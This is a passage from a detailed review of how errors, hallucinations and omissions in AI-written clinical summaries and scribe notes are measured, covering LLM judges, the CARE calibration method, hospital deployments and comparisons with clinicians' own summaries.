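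The thresholds failed when the researchers tested both methods on 261 real notes from three commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. With a new threshold chosen on the same notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions, at a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

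The researchers sell evaluation software and designed the pipeline themselves. It also resembles the way they built the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. One of the paper's authors, a physician, examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed. The physician was not told which had reached which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has confirmed that the benchmark's omissions matter in practice.

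Independent evidence suggests that language models are unreliable judges of completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether chatbots' answers to patients left out important information. The models used a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist written for each question. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, excluding one comparison that the researchers considered circular. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing them at random.

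Better prompts again changed the number of flags more than their accuracy. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B scored examples and told it to search for missing information, it flagged 68% of the incomplete answers in one dataset, up from 27%. AUROC went from 0.65 to 0.64, so the model flagged answers more readily but was no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Judges and clinicians also gave different reasons for the same verdict, which a validation study that compares only verdicts would miss. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge cited a lack of advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

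Checklists did not help in the dataset where a model had to write them, with AUROC at 0.50 or 0.51. This task differs from summarization, where listing facts first worked, because a summary has a source from which the model can take the facts. For a patient's question, the model has to work out what a good answer should contain, and if it gets this wrong, the judge will check for the wrong things.

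### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

A judge that scores every sentence needs a threshold below which a sentence is flagged for a clinician. CARE, which Bedi and colleagues published in June 2026, sets this threshold using summaries whose errors are already labelled. It is designed to keep the average amount of missed error below a limit that the hospital chooses.

CARE measures missed hallucinations and missed omissions differently. Its hallucinations are all unsupported sentences, including misstatements. For each summary, the two losses are

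hallucination loss = 1 if any hallucination is left unflagged, otherwise 0

omission loss = omissions not shown to the clinician / all omissions

Missing one hallucination counts as a complete failure, while missing one of ten omissions gives a loss of 0.1. If a summary has no omissions, its omission loss is zero. Bedi and colleagues chose the more lenient measure for omissions because a long record can have dozens of them.

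The calibration starts with GPT-5 labeling whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, and whether each sentence of the source is important and covered by the summary. GPT-5 uses a human-written summary as a guide to importance. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then does the same labeling five times without the human-written summary, and CARE averages its labels into scores between 0 and 1.

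For hallucinations, CARE tries different thresholds and picks the one that produces the fewest flags while satisfying

(summaries with a missed hallucination + 1) / (labelled summaries + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 labelled summaries and a limit of 15%, the checker may miss a hallucination in at most 14 of them at the chosen threshold, since (14 + 1) / 100 = 0.15. The 1 is added because the next summary might be a failure.

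Omissions need two thresholds, because CARE shows a source sentence to the clinician only if it seems both important and absent from the summary. There are 441 possible pairs of thresholds, and the pair that does best on the labelled examples might do so by luck. CARE therefore tests the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with those that show the clinician almost everything. A pair passes the statistical test only if its results would be surprising with a true average loss above 15%. CARE stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences.

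This procedure gives 95% confidence that the average omission loss is within the limit. It needs at least 19 labelled documents, because a perfect result on 18 could still occur by luck just over 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.054).

The importance and coverage thresholds need to be calibrated together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average omission loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the limit on every dataset.

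### Results and review burden

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from five kinds of text. They set both limits at 15% and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

| Source | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Average omission loss | Source sentences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
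| Clinic conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Findings in chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Private hospital records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

All the averages were within the limit. CARE flagged 83% to 95% of the hallucinations and showed clinicians about 90% of the omissions.

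The hallucination flags look practical because, in most of the datasets, a clinician would have to check fewer than one summary sentence in five. The omission flags look much less practical for long documents. The private hospital records averaged 358 sentences, and CARE showed the clinician 236 of them, so reading the whole record might be simpler. Despite showing so many sentences, CARE missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

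Calibration limits missed errors, but a poor judge can meet the same limit by flagging nearly everything. Only a better judge reduces the number of sentences to review. When the small model Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-5-mini on the clinic conversations, CARE had to flag every sentence of every summary to control hallucinations.

The limit can also be easy to meet when errors are rare. If only one summary in ten had any omissions, a system that showed none of them would have an average omission loss of at most 10%, below the 15% limit. Comparisons between systems should therefore also include the share of actual errors each one catches.

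### Did the flags help clinicians?

Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries from the clinic conversations and hospital stays. Their task was to highlight important source sentences missing from the summary and then edit it. They saw CARE's flags in 37 of the reviews, chosen at random.

| Share of omissions | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
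| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |

Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. The increase from 50.4% to 79.0% is less impressive than it looks because CARE's flags count as successes even if the clinician ignored them. The clinicians' own highlights, which are a better measure of what they noticed, rose by ten percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

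The final summaries also did not appear to improve more with CARE. An automated check of 70 edited summaries found that editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Only 17.7% of CARE's omission flags matched omissions that GPT-5 had labelled, so clinicians had to read many false alarms. All three clinicians were co-authors and used an earlier version of CARE, so the study is weak evidence about how the current version would work on a ward.

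### What the guarantee depends on

CARE's guarantee applies only if the labelled examples resemble the summaries it will check. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated CARE on short private records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of the summaries had a missed hallucination, which is above the limit. A hospital would need to recalibrate CARE for each new type of document, and probably whenever it changed the system that writes the summaries.

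The labels also have to be right, since the guarantee covers only errors that the labels identify. Two clinicians independently labelled a small sample. The average omission loss for clinic conversations was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0%, above the limit, by the other's. The researchers also simulated GPT-5 missing the same hallucinations that GPT-5-mini tended to miss, which is plausible because the models are related. In that simulation, the share of summaries with a missed hallucination rose to 27.1% on the private hospital records. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid relying on GPT-5's labels but would cost more.

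Finally, the guarantee holds on average over all patients and counts every omission equally. CARE could stay within its limit while doing badly on patients with unusually long stays, or while missing the most dangerous omissions.

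## How often do systems in use get facts wrong, and why do the published rates differ?

Doctors working with Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written clinical text. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports at least one error or omission in 67% of the summaries GPT-4 wrote from emergency doctors' notes. The studies tested different systems, but much of the gap comes from how they counted errors.

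Three other evaluations assessed systems that doctors were using in hospitals. Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on summaries from a chart-review tool built into the record system. *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (Grolleau and colleagues, 2026) covers a pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night on a ward at Stanford. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool from Epic at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system, as described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). Fox and colleagues also tested three commercial scribes, which turn a consultation into a note.

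| Study | Source | System | Who or what looked for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Notes on 100 emergency visits, 2012–2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Trainee doctors with the note | 10% of summaries had a misstatement, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission |
| Kahl and colleagues | Patients' charts | Tool in the record system | 10 physicians, in free-text comments | 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations reported for 147 summaries |
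| Grolleau and colleagues | Admission and progress notes, August–October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physicians who chose to give feedback | Of 100 summaries, 20 had a misstatement, 2 a hallucination and 25 an omission |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Hospital records | Epic's inpatient summaries | Automated detector | 11.79% of claims flagged as hallucinations |
| Fox and colleagues | 142 recorded or simulated consultations | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | AI models | 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one error or omission |

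The sources were mainly notes and conversations, so these rates are only indirect evidence about summaries of raw measurements.

### An old model and redacted notes

Williams and colleagues had two trainees in emergency medicine compare each summary with the doctor's note. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors or omissions. One of the ten misstatements was a real error similar to the invented gentamicin dose. A doctor had ordered paracetamol but the patient never received it, and the summary got this wrong.

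The trainees also recorded 48 hallucinations, but 15 of these arose because the university had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 filled some of the gaps with plausible words. Live records have no such redactions. Without these 15, the share of summaries with a hallucination would fall from 42% to 27%, if each was the only hallucination in its summary. Another 11 hallucinations were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged.

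A senior emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which meant a potential for permanent harm. Two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of a patient's eye pressure measurement. The third, which had the highest score in the study at 6, was a statement that a patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine. GPT-4 had written this statement in place of a redaction, so the error could not have arisen in this way from the original, unredacted note.

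These results are for GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the same study, the older GPT-3.5 made misstatements in 36% of its summaries, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The share with omissions hardly differed, at 50% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, but this comparison gives more reason to expect progress on misstatements than on omissions. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers excluded long notes and patients admitted to the hospital.

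### What physicians report from the ward

The ten physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues made 71 comments of praise, more than they made of any one kind of criticism. Besides omissions and hallucinations, 27 comments concerned token limits, which restrict how much of a chart the model can take in, and 20 concerned confusing content. Assuming no summary drew two comments of the same kind, physicians reported an omission in 31% of summaries and a hallucination in 3%.

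MedAgentBrief's results show a similar pattern. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each summary from the admission note and the latest progress note, then revised it using the other notes in date order, with cross-checks and citations. Over ten weeks, it produced 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges. The ward's 11 physicians used AI text in 219 of those discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries.

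They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk. The omissions were mostly of three kinds: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers add that physicians could identify these omissions during review, which is necessarily true because the count includes only omissions that physicians identified.

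The feedback also came from an unrepresentative set of summaries. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. Suppose that 20% of the used summaries had an omission, and 60% of the unused ones. The feedback would then show

(88 × 20% + 12 × 60%) / 100 ≈ 25%,

which matches the published figure, but the rate for all 384 discharges would be

(219 × 20% + 165 × 60%) / 384 ≈ 37%.

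The 20% and 60% are hypothetical. The unused summaries may have been no worse than the others, since some physicians may have written their own first. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, lists a small sample, a single site and less seriously ill patients as further limits.

The way people search for omissions probably matters even more. Lin and colleagues' two clinicians had a list of possible omissions to check, and both confirmed at least one in 24 of 25 summaries (96%) by the same model. The prompts and patients were different, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between 25% and 96%. A reviewer with a list has to consider each item, including omissions that may not stand out to a busy physician commenting on a draft.

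### An automated count at Mount Sinai

Bodanki and colleagues built an automated detector that splits a summary into individual claims and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, tested it on five, and ran it on another 671, which contained 40,452 claims. On average, each summary contained about 60 claims, and the detector flagged seven of them.

On the five test summaries, the detector agreed with physicians about 286 of 295 claims and disagreed about the other nine, or 3%. If it wrongly flagged 3% of all claims, a quarter of its flags would be false alarms. Five summaries are too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients. At Duke, a hand check of five of Scout's outputs found that most of an LLM judge's flags were false alarms, so the 11.79% is better read as a rate of flags than as a rate of errors.

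The Epic tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. This may be partly intended, since Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes its inpatient tool as analyzing recent data and highlighting important updates. A hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the unused notes contained something the reader needed.

When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. The published rate therefore describes the tool's average output, and a doctor who has checked one version still has to check any new one.

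### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after people complained of errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from patients. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of the cases. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that has a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

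These cases show that clinicians miss some serious errors in ordinary practice. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many consultations the 44 stories came from, and patients with a complaint were probably more likely to write in. The stories also leave out errors that no patient noticed. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

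Twenty-seven AI scribes are in use in England's health service, and many of them need no approval as medical devices. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, explains the rules in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. According to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), a product is exempt if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Some scribes with other functions count as medical devices.

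The exemption relies on the clinician to catch errors. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates object that nobody has trained clinicians to assess these products. The Royal College of Physicians warns that regulators could treat similar products differently according to how companies market them, because so much depends on the maker's stated purpose.

### Sentences, summaries and users

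A rate per sentence always looks lower than a rate per note for the same text. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, and errors fall independently, the share of notes with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of sentences per note. With Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% and notes of 25 sentences, this gives 1 − 0.9853²⁵ ≈ 31%. The length of the notes has a large effect:

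| Sentences per note | Notes with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 50 | 52% |

A system that writes long notes can make more errors per note than one that writes short notes, even if its sentences are just as reliable.

Errors tend to cluster. More than a quarter of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues counted came from 25 notes written with one bad prompt. For a given error rate, clustering lowers the share of notes affected. If every affected 25-sentence note had three hallucinations, the same 1.47% rate would mean that only 12% of notes had any. When a study publishes both the sentence and note rates, readers don't have to estimate one from the other.

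At the Mount Sinai rate, where 11.79% of claims are hallucinations, the same formula implies that over 99.9% of 60-claim summaries would contain at least one hallucination.

Surveys often use a third denominator, the number of users. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff surveyed reported hallucinations. The share of notes with a hallucination could be much lower. If 1% of notes contained one that the user noticed, about 40% of users who had each written 50 notes would have seen at least one. Only a fifth of those who reported hallucinations said they were frequent. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs from August 2025, asked about frequency directly. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% reported errors "often" or "always". This is more informative, but doctors may differ in what they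 mean by "often".

### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which the study calls A, B and C. Of these consultations, 57 were British recordings with actors as patients, 45 were American, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for nearly every consultation. None had access to a patient record.

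Claude Opus 5 then searched every note twelve times, the first eleven times for one particular kind of error each and the last time for any other errors. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 compared each candidate with the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject it if rejecting it was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

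The reviewers upheld 618 findings, or about one candidate in ten. Because several searches could find the same mistake, these probably represent about 265 distinct errors. The repetition does not affect the main result, which is that 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one. The six largest groups were:

| Group | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | A dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets became one |
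| Invented name or sex | 93 | The name was inaudible, so the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Examinations that never took place | 42 | A note on a telephone call described an examination of a rash |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book appeared as performed |

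As GPT-4 did with the redacted notes, the scribes filled gaps with plausible details. Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic, where the software can often take the patient's name and sex from the record. Excluding the invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had an error.

The overall rate of 31.3% also depends on the mix of notes. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American consultations, and between 13% and 19% for those the researchers wrote. It also varied by product, from 21.3% for Scribe A to 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A supplied half of the notes, which lowers the overall rate. Weighting the three products equally would raise it to 34.7%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because Scribe A did not have to interpret audio.

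### One instruction changes the count

To find out how much of the result came from the reviewers rather than the scribes, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors. The evidence and settings were the same, but a lenient instruction replaced the strict one. It told the model to uphold a candidate error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record. The instruction is lenient about what counts as an error, so it makes the scribes' results worse.

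| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Share upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 for disagreements | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of upheld errors by more than eight and raised the share of notes with an error from just over a quarter to almost all. The rate also depended on the model, with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction flagging about twice as many notes as Claude. Using both models and a tiebreak gave almost the same result as using Claude alone, so adding a second model and a tiebreak does not guarantee a neutral count.

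Other researchers have seen the same effect on a smaller scale. The hallucination rate that Vachhani and colleagues measured fell by almost three quarters when their judge accepted reasonable inferences. Fox and colleagues also cite a preprint in which a company found errors in 24.4% of its notes when it used an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when it used clinicians.

Clinicians' checks do not settle which instruction is right. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 findings that had passed the strict review, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. This is good evidence that the strict count contains few false alarms. But the two also accepted all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with these findings, which suggests that the strict count is too low. Another possibility is that clinicians tend to accept any error that someone points out to them, since the two called 45 of 46 items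 genuine. The panel had also rated these 13 candidates as important, and clinicians might have accepted a smaller share of the thousands of rejected candidates that it had rated as less important.

The strict instruction changed the kinds of error found as well as their number. The panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about doses or measurements, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, where the reviewer has to decide what the note should have contained, and 4.5% of candidates in which a scribe recorded a plan as done or a possibility as definite. Most clinicians would regard this last kind of error as dangerous, and it includes the invented gentamicin dose.

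This helps to explain why omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but 23.1% in the census. The scribes in the census did not necessarily omit less. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and an auditor who requires it in the right section would have counted those. The gap is much smaller when studies are compared by the share of notes with an omission, which was 15.4% in the census and 18% in a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes.

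### How much can a small sample show?

Even a perfect checker can't establish that errors are rare from a small number of summaries. If a fraction p of all summaries contain an error, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. For 100 summaries,

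(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%.

When a review of n summaries finds no cases of a problem, the upper 95% confidence limit on the problem's true rate is roughly 3/n. The MedAgentBrief physicians reported no severe harm potential in 100 summaries, which is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 33.

That calculation assumes a random sample and a checker who never misses an error. If checkers noticed only half of the errors, finding none in 100 summaries would be consistent with a true error rate of up to nearly 6%. If physicians chose the sample themselves, no formula gives a dependable upper limit.

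A small sample with only one error gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, clinicians found one hallucination in 60 heart ultrasound reports that a model had rewritten for patients. The model had wrongly inferred that a patient needed a pacemaker. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.9%, and the researchers rightly state that the result does not establish safety.

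Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated conversations. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information. These results were enough to question whether the province should recommend the scribes, but they can't show how often the scribes fail with real patients.

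Comparing two systems takes more summaries than many hospitals might expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed from each system is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A hospital would need about 290 summaries from each of two products to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 20%. The 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again gave a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish them. Several notes from one consultation also provide less information than the same number from different consultations, because whatever causes an error in one scribe's note may also cause one in another's.

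### What a published rate has to state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, according to Fox and colleagues, but there is no agreed standard for measuring that rate. A supplier could therefore meet the requirement with almost any number. One company's score of 90.2% for capturing information, for example, counts an omission as a defect only if it is major or critical.

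Readers can compare two error rates only if the publications report each rate's denominator, the number of summaries tested, how the researchers chose them, and a confidence interval. The publications must also describe the source material, including whether the system had the patient's record, and give the system's version or at least the test dates. Fox and colleagues could give only dates because none of the three companies supplied a version number.

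A published error rate needs a detailed definition of an error, including whether the count covers omissions, reasonable inferences, facts in the wrong section and errors too minor to affect care. If nobody looked for one of these, its rate is unknown, not zero. The publication should also include the reviewers' instructions and report how often the reviewers were wrong when someone checked their work. A supplier that can't release its instructions could have an outside team review the same summaries using publicly available instructions.

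In the census, three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 recorded or simulated consultations in June and August 2026, without patient records. AI reviewers, told to reject every candidate error or omission they defensibly could, upheld at least one in 177 of the notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). A physician author agreed with 20 of the 21 findings in one sample, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another.

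## Do clinicians' own summaries contain fewer errors?

A hospital that rejects an AI tool because of its errors will still rely on clinicians' summaries, which also contain errors. The most direct comparison of AI and clinician summaries is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which doctors checked both against the same notes and counted the errors.

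The researchers used 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. For each stay, they compared an account GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes with the one a physician had written for the discharge summary. Two hospital doctors checked both accounts for errors without knowing which one the physician had written, and a third reviewer merged duplicate errors.

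| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Misstatements | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 Turbo made 60% more errors than the physicians, mainly because it left out twice as many important facts. The difference in hallucinations was small enough to be due to chance. Individual errors had almost the same average potential for harm, 1.35 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.34 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 7. The scores for whole summaries differed more, 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.36 for the physicians, probably because the errors added up. Eleven errors, six by GPT-4 Turbo and five by physicians, could have caused permanent harm, and ten of them were omissions.

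Yet reviewers rated the two kinds of summary similarly for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5) and had no clear preference. A hospital that collected only those ratings would have missed the difference in errors.

### Other checks against the record

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) found no such gap in errors in their British study, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven GPs wrote fictional records for 70 patients, each with ten consultations. For each record, GPT-4 and a GP who had not written it each produced a summary of about 100 words, following the same instruction. Three other GPs rated each pair of summaries with the full record available.

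The raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They also thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information. But they gave the clinicians' summaries a higher overall score, 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00, possibly in part because GPT-4 included more superfluous information. The raters agreed that the summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings of the clinicians' summaries, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's.

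The raters were supposed to be blind to authorship, but they identified the author correctly 89.8% of the time. These seven GPs had also written the records and the human summaries, and all were co-authors of the study, so they may have favoured the style they would have used themselves.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the largest comparison, which Goldsmith and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*. Practising physicians assessed 649 discharge summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini, a small model, against the full records of patients at five London sites. They were 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve the AI summaries with minor edits or none.

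The assessors also scored each summary's potential for harm from missing or incorrect information. The score was 3 or higher for 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plans and requested actions after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. These scores reflect the assessors' judgement of risk rather than the number of errors. Yesil does not mention whether the assessors knew who had written each summary. Half of the patients stayed three days or less, so the results may not apply to long, complicated stays.

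### Quality ratings

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a university hospital in the Netherlands. Each pair had one summary by a physician and an unedited one by GPT-4o, working inside Epic's record system. GPT-4o wrote from the patient's notes and coded diagnoses, and received laboratory results and vital signs only where the notes mentioned them. Two clinicians rated each pair on three scales from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written each summary.

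| Median score | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The equal scores for correctness are weak evidence, because the raters did not have the patients' records. They could not have detected a potassium result that was wrong but plausible. They also reported no hallucinations. At the rate found in San Francisco, where reviewers had the notes, GPT-4o's 292 summaries would have contained about 67 hallucinations. GPT-4o may hallucinate less than GPT-4 Turbo, but much of the difference is probably because the raters lacked the records.

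The medians also don't reflect the worst summaries. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care, but only 85.3% of GPT-4o's. They both rejected nine of GPT-4o's and none of the physicians'. Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of these left out the course of the patient's illness.

Human authors have also scored higher in studies with other kinds of input. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers documented the same five primary care cases. Thirty blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every item of a modified PDQI-9. However, five cases is a very small sample, and raters using PDQI-9 have sometimes disagreed badly. A scribe company's comparison, which used a single yes-or-no question to measure hallucinations, found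 them in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' summaries of patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward scored higher for correctness than AI summaries, averaging 4.90 out of 5 compared with 4.52. Raters gave AI summaries a 3 for correctness in 13 of 150 ratings, and physicians' summaries a 3 in 2 of 150. AI summaries also scored lower for patient safety, at 4.06 compared with 4.50.

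None of these comparisons used raw measurements as the source, as the much older BT-45 study did.

### After a doctor has edited the draft

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to edit an AI draft before signing it. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) simulated this step at NYU Langone, a New York health system, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They chose 100 admissions lasting four to eight days. For each, they had an AI draft from Epic's tool and the account physicians had written during the patient's stay.

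Ten residents (trainee doctors) edited the texts without knowing who had written them. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

That is weak evidence that the AI drafts were more accurate. The residents edited to a standard that required text to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation (here, both hallucinations and misstatements). The researchers had spent six weeks refining the AI's prompt to meet the same standard, while the physicians had written their summaries as part of their ordinary work. The measure also counts changed characters, so rewriting a clumsy sentence adds far more than correcting a wrong potassium value.

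Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions. In 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged that the physicians' version contained less confabulation, though usually only slightly less. They judged that the AI version contained less in 9.5%, and they saw no difference in the rest. The attendings also rated the AI versions as more complete.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes these as inaccuracies in the AI drafts, but the attendings saw the text only after it was edited. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, or the residents may have removed fewer of them. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents did not know the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to spot.

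### Why do the results conflict?

The five comparisons of whole-record or hospital-stay summaries differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Human authors | Did raters have the record? | More accurate | More complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco study | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians at work | Yes | Physicians | Physicians |
| Shemtob and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPs taking part in a study | Yes | Similar | AI |
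| Yesil | GPT-4o mini | Clinicians at work | Yes | AI | AI |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Physicians at work | No | Similar | Physicians |
| Small and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Physicians at work, then residents editing | For ten minutes | Physicians | AI |

The choice of model explains little about how the results compare with clinicians'. GPT-4o mini did best against clinicians, although it is the smallest of the newer models in the table. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors, but the table gives no reason to assume that a better model always does better against clinicians.

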